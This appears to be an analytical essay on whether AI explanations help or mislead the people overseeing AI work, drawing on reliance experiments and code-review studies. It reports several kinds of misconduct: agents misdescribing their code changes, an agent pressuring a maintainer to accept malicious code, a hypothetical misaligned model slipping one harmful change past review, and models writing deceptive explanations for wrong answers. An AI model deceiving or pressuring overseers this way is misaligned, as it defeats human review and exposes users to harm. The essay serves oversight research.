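# Model explanations as a means of persuading overseers

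## What it means to oversee a model through its own explanations

Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a task and then explain why their work is right. The people and AI systems that check the work often rely on that explanation when deciding whether to accept the work. A good explanation can save them hours, but it can also persuade them to approve work that is wrong. A model that had developed aims its developers never intended could use its explanations to get harmful work approved.

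Suppose a model proposes a change to the login system of a company's website, with four hundred lines of code spread over six files. According to the model's own description, the change tidies up the handling of expired sessions, all the existing tests pass, and users will notice nothing. A reviewer has ten minutes to approve or reject the change. That is too little time to read all the code carefully, so the reviewer reads the description, opens the two files it names as important, finds roughly what they expected, and decides.

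A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, submitted with a description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests that AI coding agents wrote for public software projects. They flagged 1.7% as having descriptions that clearly did not match the code. When they sorted 432 fully or partly mismatched cases by hand, the most common fault (45.4%) was describing changes that the agent had never made. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. This is only partly reassuring, because the scoring method picked up coarse mismatches that a reviewer can spot quickly, such as descriptions of tests when no test file had changed. Both the method and the reviewer would probably have missed a description that named the right files but misstated what the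 code in them does.

An agent may also seek approval for code that it knows to be harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

### The overseer in training and in deployment

The reviewer in the login case is an *overseer*, the person or model that decides whether to accept, reward or act on another model's output. An *explanation* is any text a model supplies to justify its output. Some writers call this a "rationale" or "justification".

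Overseers make these decisions at two stages of a model's lifecycle. During training, their ratings become the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers usually train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher. If raters liked an output because its explanation impressed them, the adjustment strengthens the habit of writing impressive explanations, regardless of the quality of the work.

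In deployment, approval lets an action go ahead, such as merging code or sending a payment. A mistaken approval lets through one bad action, which may be irreversible, while a pattern of mistaken ratings in training can affect everything the model does afterwards.

The overseer can also be an AI. Anthropic has its own model, Claude, automatically review proposed changes to its codebase before they can merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that many AI-written pull requests in public projects receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviews that do occur.

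### Why overseers lean on explanations

Overseers rely on a model's explanations partly because of the volume of its work. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging, and in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code review in the public code of 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with visible AI involvement, and to 46% for changes without it. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by then, so reviewers may have been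 writing about as many comments as before, but across much more code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said that they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. Records of actual reviews look less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their experience. Some of this relaxation would be sensible if the agents' code improved over those months, which the study could not rule out because it had no direct measure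 of quality.

More reviewers would help with the volume of work, but not with work that a reviewer could not have done. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from a user who must decide whether to accept the claim of an argument they could not have produced. Research on *scalable oversight* asks how an overseer with limited time and ability can supervise a more capable system, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets the strict requirement that the method stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Such an overseer cannot compare the output with their own answer, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as test results, the model's track record or its explanation. The explanation is usually the easiest of these to get.

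Overseers have some reason to rely on a model's explanations. Zhang and colleagues cite work by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people tend to judge other people's arguments better than they scrutinise their own. Many proofs are also far easier to follow than to find. But overseers may not grow more careful as the work gets harder. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and co-workers with 385 developers, in which greater code complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

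### Convincing, correct, faithful, checkable

An explanation is *convincing* if it makes the overseer more inclined to accept the output. It is *correct* if its statements about the work are true. It is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to its output, and *checkable* if the overseer can test the support it gives with the resources they have.

Much of the research deals with the difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one, which reflects the model's actual reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call convincing explanations "plausible" and point out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.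 If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may have no idea what the prediction is based on.

An unfaithful explanation can still be harmless. A model asked whether 91 is prime might answer no and explain that 7 times 13 is 91. If the model answered no because the question's wording hinted at it, and found the factors only afterwards, its explanation is unfaithful. But it is also correct, and anyone can check it with one multiplication, so the unfaithfulness does no harm to an overseer who only wants to know whether 91 is prime. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a plausible and objectively correct explanation is still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

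Other combinations are possible in the login case. If the change keeps expired sessions alive for an extra day, the assurance that users will notice nothing is convincing but incorrect for anyone whose stolen laptop stays logged in. A claim that the new code will stay fast with ten million users might be correct, but a reviewer with ten minutes and no test servers cannot check it. A model might also write that it chose a software library because it was the first search result. This explanation is faithful and shows the reviewer where to look, though it would convince almost nobody.

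Whether an explanation can be checked depends on the overseer as well as the text. A colleague with the right equipment, for example, could test the ten-million-user claim in an afternoon. The overseer also needs something to check against that the model does not control. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts, and the organiser compares selected speakers and rooms with records that the model's arguments cannot change.

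An overseer can detect only one of the four properties just by reading an explanation. Checking whether the explanation is correct takes work, and checking whether it is faithful is harder. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers estimate faithfulness through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. The same difficulty affects the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. That reasoning often reads like a derivation, but it can leave out factors that decided the answer, and *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that the text's apparent rationality can raise trust without justifying it.

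An overseer can verify every statement in an explanation and still approve a bad change, because the explanation may leave out something important. For example, every sentence in the login description could be true even if the description doesn't mention the extra day.

### Persuading, deceiving and manipulating

Researchers define persuasion and manipulation in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias. The study treats deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

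*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from deception by how a system behaves. A system persuades if it acts as though the claim it promotes were true, and deceives if it does not. This test is practical because nobody has to settle whether a model believes anything. Suppose the model in the login case assures the reviewer that a function is no longer in use. By this test, it has deceived the reviewer if it goes on to call the function, but not if it treats the function as unused in its own work, even if the claim is wrong.

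Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), definitions based on bypassing reason miss some familiar cases, such as charm and peer pressure. In code review, an explanation that flattered the reviewer's expertise or dwelt on the release deadline might count as manipulation.

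The broad sense of persuasion is the useful one for studying oversight, because a bad change does the same damage whether the model was lying about it or mistaken. Intent still matters, because a model trying to deceive can choose where to mislead the overseer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes deception between AI agents as requiring the skill of identifying what the target cannot independently verify. A mistaken model isn't choosing its errors this way, so the overseer will sometimes be able to see them.

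### Overreliance as a pair of acceptance rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many people approve the permission requests by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't conclude it from the 97% approval rate, because most of the requests are probably safe and even a perfectly attentive user would approve most of them.

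Two rates are needed to tell whether an overseer is paying attention or responding by reflex: the share of correct outputs the overseer accepts, and the share of wrong outputs the overseer accepts. The second rate measures *overreliance*, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A low first rate means the overseer is rejecting correct outputs, which researchers call underreliance. An explanation helps the overseer tell correct outputs from wrong ones if it widens the gap between the two rates. If it raises both rates together, the overseer accepts more outputs but is no better at judging them.

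This easily goes unnoticed. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 correct and 100 wrong. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 70% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 80% and 70%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 900) | 630 | 720 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 100) | 60 | 70 |
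| All outputs accepted | 690 | 790 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 8.7% | 8.9% |

The overseer now approves a hundred more outputs, of which ninety are correct and ten are wrong. The team would get the same mix by drawing outputs from the model at random, so the explanations made the overseer approve more often without helping the overseer tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A team that watched only the bottom two rows would still be pleased, because approvals rose and the error rate among approved work hardly moved.

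The ratio of the two rates measures how much an approval is worth as evidence. Before the overseer looks, the odds that an output is correct are 9 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by the acceptance rate for correct outputs divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Without explanations the multiplier is 70/60, and the odds rise to 10.5 to 1. With explanations it is 80/70, and they rise to about 10.3 to 1. Nearly all of the confidence that an approved output deserves comes from the model's good average, and very little of it from the overseer. (The gap between 80% and 70% is an instance of what researchers call a *truth advantage*, the extent to which an arguer persuades more often when defending a true answer than a false one.)

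Now suppose that the model is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and overseers did not intend, and that it deliberately submits one harmful change while doing honest work on everything else. Its 90% record doesn't protect the overseer, because the model chooses in advance which output will be bad. The chance that the harmful change is approved is the acceptance rate for wrong outputs, which is 70% with an explanation and would have been 60% without one. Most of the risk in this example therefore comes from the overseer's limited ability to spot wrong outputs even without an explanation.

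The true figure could be worse than 70%, because 70% is an average over ordinary mistakes, including glaring ones that a model selecting its own case can avoid. A misaligned model also writes both the answer and the explanation. This gives it more freedom than the outside attacker described in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), who can change the explanation that reaches a human decision-maker but not the answer.

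### The argument in four premises

The worry about explanations and oversight can be put as an argument:

1. Explanations raise the overseer's acceptance of wrong outputs as well as of correct ones.
2. Models can explain wrong outputs convincingly.
3. Training, or misaligned aims, could lead models to do so.
4. The overseer lacks a check that would expose the error.

Therefore, approval that a model has won by its own explanation is weak evidence that the output is good.

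"Weak" here means that an approval should shift the odds only a little, as measured by the multiplier above. The first premise supports that conclusion only if the effect it describes is large enough. Suppose explanations raised acceptance of wrong outputs from 2% to 5% while the overseer accepted 80% of correct ones. The premise would be true as worded, but an approval would still multiply the odds by 16, which is fairly good evidence.

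The first, second and fourth premises together describe a system that fails by accident. The damage is then roughly proportional to the model's ordinary error rate, as in the table, and falls as models improve. If the third premise also holds, better models would not necessarily do less damage, because a more capable model with bad aims would make fewer mistakes but could still get the one output that served those aims approved. The third premise is also the most speculative of the four, because it concerns what models might come to do.

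The fourth premise varies most from task to task. It is false for the factors of 91 and, for most reviewers, true for the claim about ten million users. When a practical check exists and the overseer carries it out, the other three premises matter much less, because a description of bad code can't change the result of a test that the code fails.

The argument applies only where somebody must approve the output before it can have consequences. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that a misaligned system can do harm only to the extent that people accept its conclusions or follow its advice. That is true of a system that only gives advice, but an agent that can already run commands on its own can do harm without persuading anyone.

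## How explanations change the acceptance of wrong advice

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already testing the first premise, that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong outputs as well as correct ones. In a typical experiment, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The researchers then compare people who also saw an explanation with people who did not. Such studies surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and mostly used systems that output a label, such as "positive" or "negative". The explanation usually highlighted words or ranked the factors behind the label.

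In many early studies, people made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. In an experiment by Lai and co-workers on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. The people with help would have done better by accepting every recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes people who score well this way as merely complying with the system.

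Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a written argument of one or two sentences for the LSAT questions.

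Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made almost no difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, participants scored 89% with the AI's confidence score alone and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. They concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

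Book reviews were an exception. When the AI got one wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone could correctly classify the reviews that the AI got wrong, and participants were told after every answer whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the AI on that task. The LSAT result calls for some caution because one of the researchers wrote the arguments by hand, including those for the wrong options. No software of the time could explain such answers.

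### Acceptance rates in newer experiments

Language models write their own explanations in fluent prose, usually without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was correct half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search the web themselves.

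ChatGPT wrote the explanations in 2024. To get comparable texts for right and wrong answers, the researchers gave it an answer and asked why that answer was correct. This makes the explanations for wrong answers somewhat artificial, although Kim and colleagues report that they resembled what ChatGPT wrote when given only the question.

Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. A rise of 4.6 points on about 300 answers could be chance. But explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers when sources were present, from 68.2% to 76.9%, and across both conditions the increase was from 73.2% to 79.9%. (People agreed with wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

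In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, based on photographs, specifications and the asking price. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a short explanation from the model.

Explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, which is not a significant change. These results don't establish that explanations help with correct advice without increasing acceptance of wrong advice, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, which makes the second comparison much less precise than the first. The 95% confidence interval is compatible with acceptance of wrong advice having fallen to roughly 56% or risen to roughly 68%.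 Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect of explanations differed between right and wrong advice and found no significant difference.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of explanation for the same advice in an earlier pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to approve or reject loan applications with help from an AI that was right two times in three. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the AI gave to each feature of an application, such as income or credit score, and a third saw the profit or loss the AI predicted for each decision.

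Overreliance was 62.5% with feature weights, almost the same as the 62.0% without an explanation. It was 70.9% with predicted outcomes, but the sample was small and the difference was not significant. Most of the increase came from cases where the AI predicted a loss. This fits the well-known finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and it suggests that the content of an explanation can matter as much as its presence.

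The table presents these results using the terms of the previous section. The last column shows the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that the advice is right.

| Experiment | Right advice accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong advice accepted, without → with explanation | Multiplier, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | 0.86 → 0.94 |
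| Kim and colleagues, with sources | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% | 1.08 → 1.04 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 1.17 → 1.20 |
| Jakubik and colleagues, feature weights | 79.8% → 81.6% | 62.0% → 62.5% | 1.29 → 1.31 |
| Jakubik and colleagues, predicted outcomes | 79.8% → 83.8% | 62.0% → 70.9% | 1.29 → 1.18 |

(The rates for right advice without an explanation and with feature weights in Jakubik and colleagues' study follow from the overall accuracy they report.)

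In every row, people accepted wrong advice more often with explanations, but the size of the increase varied widely and was not always significant. Explanations barely changed the multipliers, raising some and lowering others. The multipliers were also low with or without explanations. Even the best, 1.31, would raise odds of 9 to 1 only to about 12 to 1. This may be the more worrying result for an overseer, because these people's approval would not have been worth much even if the explanations had been removed.

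I could find no sign in these figures that explanations taught people to tell right advice from wrong.

 

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and co-workers, which pooled the results of many experiments, is consistent with this. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, it found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not improve it further. The analysis predates most work on explanations by language models. It also measured performance, which can stay level when people accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

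Accepting more advice can still be sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person should follow the AI when unsure, and it would be odd to call this a mistake in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. Similarly, in the used-car experiment, explanations that led participants to accept more advice also made them more accurate. Participants rejected correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of it, but none of the four groups averaged above 67%.

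This is a good argument for using explanations as decision aids, but a much weaker one for using them in oversight, because an overseer who accepts everything adds no protection.

### Length, detail and tone

People also respond to the length and manner of explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

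The researchers used AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations passed very little of it on to readers.

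In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Some participants saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements). The experiments measured confidence rather than acceptance, but an overseer who becomes more confident in both right and wrong answers will presumably approve more of both.

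*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of both detail and tone. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions, read an AI's response, and rated them again. Responses with more citations, facts and statistics made people more likely to reverse their position. Neutral responses moved beliefs furthest towards the AI's position, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses ("undoubtedly") and 10.6 for hedged ones. But emphatic responses were no better than hedged ones at getting people to reverse their position.

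Wu and colleagues' AI was always right on the factual claims, so their experiment cannot show whether detail also makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. It does show that a model can persuade without sounding boastful, using a neutral tone, which was their model's default.

A model's tone can also help people judge its answers. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. That benefit depends on the model expressing doubt when doubt is warranted.

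### Why people accept more

One proposed mechanism is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Jakubik and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which even explanations with random content made people follow an AI more often. In Kim and colleagues' study, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Length and fluency could have the same effect, since people often associate them with expertise.

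Explanations may also make people feel that they understand an answer, so they stop looking for problems. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Among responses with explanations but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. Participants could also write a follow-up question, and did so for 65.3% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but for only 27.6% when an explanation was added. This effect is serious for oversight because overseers often find faults by asking another question.

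Mishra and colleagues found that apparent corroboration can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Alongside the overall advice on a car's price, some participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the verdicts agreed, participants who saw them overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who didn't. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model.

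The third mechanism is the effort of checking. Theta's sources were mostly accurate and took one click to open, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they did not. This difference may be because more careful people opened more sources, and even those who opened one still got the answer wrong most of the time.

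### When explanations reduce overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task, either by solving it or by checking the AI's answer, against the gain from being right. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort, so people do that unless the gain justifies the effort of engaging. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier, but has little effect if reading it takes as much work as doing the task.

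Five studies with 731 participants in total tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, where people could find the exit easily, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the recommendation. Checking whether the path crosses a wall is far quicker than solving a maze of that size.

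When the same path was written out as directions ("left, up, right"), overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and about the same as with no explanation. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, though a list of directions isn't fluent prose, and the researchers had deliberately removed interface features that might encourage trust.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version that made the error obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result supports the view that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

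People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A rough calculation shows why. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check gains at most 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Checking is worth even less to overseers of very reliable models. If the AI were wrong one time in a hundred, a perfect check would gain at most half a cent even at the higher rate, and a person who weighed only their own effort and reward would often skip it.

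Fok and Weld claim that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computational problem, which lets anyone check a solution quickly even though finding it may take enormous effort. They think that, as with the factors of 91, the faithfulness of such an explanation matters little for a single decision.

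To support this, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. In the 24 where it did not, the explanation never clearly helped people and AI together outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. In the other five, the combination outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they did the sorting, and "allows verification" leaves room for judgement. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed how easy the explanation was to check and then observed a change in overreliance.

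An explanation may also let a person verify only part of an AI's answer. Fok and Weld describe the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A path to the AI's chosen exit proves that the exit is reachable, but the person would need the shortest paths to all three to know that it is the nearest. If the path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the exit might still be the right one. In many tasks, explanations don't allow even this much checking. For example, an AI might call a hostile film review positive and highlight its few kind sentences. The highlighted words are positive, so the reader learns of the mistake only by reading the rest.

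This helps explain the conflicting results. Overreliance fell where the explanation exposed the error and people already knew enough to recognise it, for example that a path cannot cross a wall. Overreliance rose or stayed about the same where people could not test the reasons an explanation offered. Kim and colleagues' experiment contains both cases. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and 73.2% when there was no explanation. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of the gap could come from the questions themselves.

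This protection is fragile because it depends on the error showing in the explanation. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, and a model trying to get a wrong answer accepted would have no reason to draw the path through the wall.

### From paid volunteers to trained overseers

Researchers recruited nearly all of these participants online from the general public and paid them a few dollars. Participants spent about 17 seconds on a beer review and about a minute on one of Theta's answers. There is reason to expect a professional code reviewer to do better, because such a person knows more, has more at stake and can run tests. Higher rewards reduced overreliance in the mazes, and used-car buyers who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues had excluded car dealers and professional appraisers because they expected these experts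 to do too well.

Other differences point in the opposite direction. Overseers will increasingly judge work that they could not have done themselves, which makes them more like Theta's users than like experts working in a familiar field. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, where most people lacked the relevant knowledge, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Professional reviewers also face long queues and grow more lenient with experience, as the code review records in the previous section suggest.

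The exact percentages from these experiments therefore should not be applied to professional oversight. The finding that the effect depends on checking is more likely to apply, because experts also have limited time and knowledge. The contradictions that protected some of Theta's users appeared in answers of fewer than 180 words, short enough for a careful reader to compare every pair of statements. Kim and colleagues warn that such contradictions may have little or no effect in a long, complex response that requires specialist knowledge.

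## Explanations written to defend a wrong answer

A model trying to mislead people would avoid contradictions like Theta's if it could. The second premise is that models can explain wrong answers well enough to convince people. Researchers have tested this by telling a model to argue for an answer they know is false, then measuring how much the argument persuades people.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *adversarial helpfulness* for cases where a model's explanation makes a wrong answer look right. In the study, models argued for the second-best option in multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Crowdworkers rated how convincing that option was, from 1 to 5, with and without the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while those of GPT-3.5 and an early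 Claude raised it by 0.1 or less. The crowdworkers also rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so not many of them can have noticed a false statement.

These options were fairly easy to defend because Ajwani and colleagues picked ones only slightly worse than the right answer. For example, one question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the model had to argue for "trouble". Nobody rated the right answers, so the study can't show whether the wrong ones became equally convincing.

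### What an explanation adds to a wrong verdict

People may accept a wrong answer because an AI gave it or because the explanation persuaded them. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects. In the study, 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false, and was wrong about half the time. Participants could then revise their ratings. Roughly half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote explanations for both right and wrong verdicts, and the researchers discarded the poorer ones.

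A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result deserves less weight because the researchers had not planned the comparison before collecting their data, and because an honest explanation often agrees with what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to change.

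Some explanations would not have supported the verdict even if every statement in them had been true. People believed false headlines less after reading these than after reading explanations that did support the verdict, so they were responding to the quality of the reasoning and not just to the presence of reasons.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested trivia. One of its sample items wrongly treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. The published version reports only the tests with news headlines.

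### Equal trust in right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues used a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and harder material. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on, such as the explanation, their own knowledge or their general trust in AI.

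| What people said their trust was based on | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of trials, and in those trials they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers more than wrong ones. They trusted wrong answers nearly as much as everyone else did (4.47) but trusted right answers more, so their knowledge seems to have helped them recognise right answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones.

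The small gap between 4.53 and 4.59 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, so a person who spotted an error would tend to cite their own knowledge and be left out of the first row. Across all trials, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An average of 4.53 is also only just above the midpoint of the scale.

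The overall figure averages over large differences between questions. On easy ones, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98). On the hardest ones, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business. In mathematics, law and history, they trusted right answers more, by at least a full point. Fan and colleagues suggest that people could follow and test the reasoning in those subjects, whereas a medical explanation that cites facts and figures is hard to question without medical knowledge.

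Explanations that resembled neutral expert writing kept trust highest. Those with citations or statistics did well in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. Wu and colleagues had found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Fan and colleagues also rank specific combinations of style and evidence, but that ranking is unreliable because their design allows 126 combinations, with only about 50 wrong-answer trials for each. Some of the top combinations probably ranked high by chance.

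The experiment has two larger weaknesses as a test of the second premise. It measured how much trust people reported, but never had them accept or reject an answer. It also never showed a wrong answer without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from the explanation. People might have rated a wrong answer to a hard medical question nearly the same without any explanation.

### Advisers with a track record

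Overseers usually work with the same model many times, so they should have a chance to learn how reliable it is. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with advisers that were always right, right half the time or never right.

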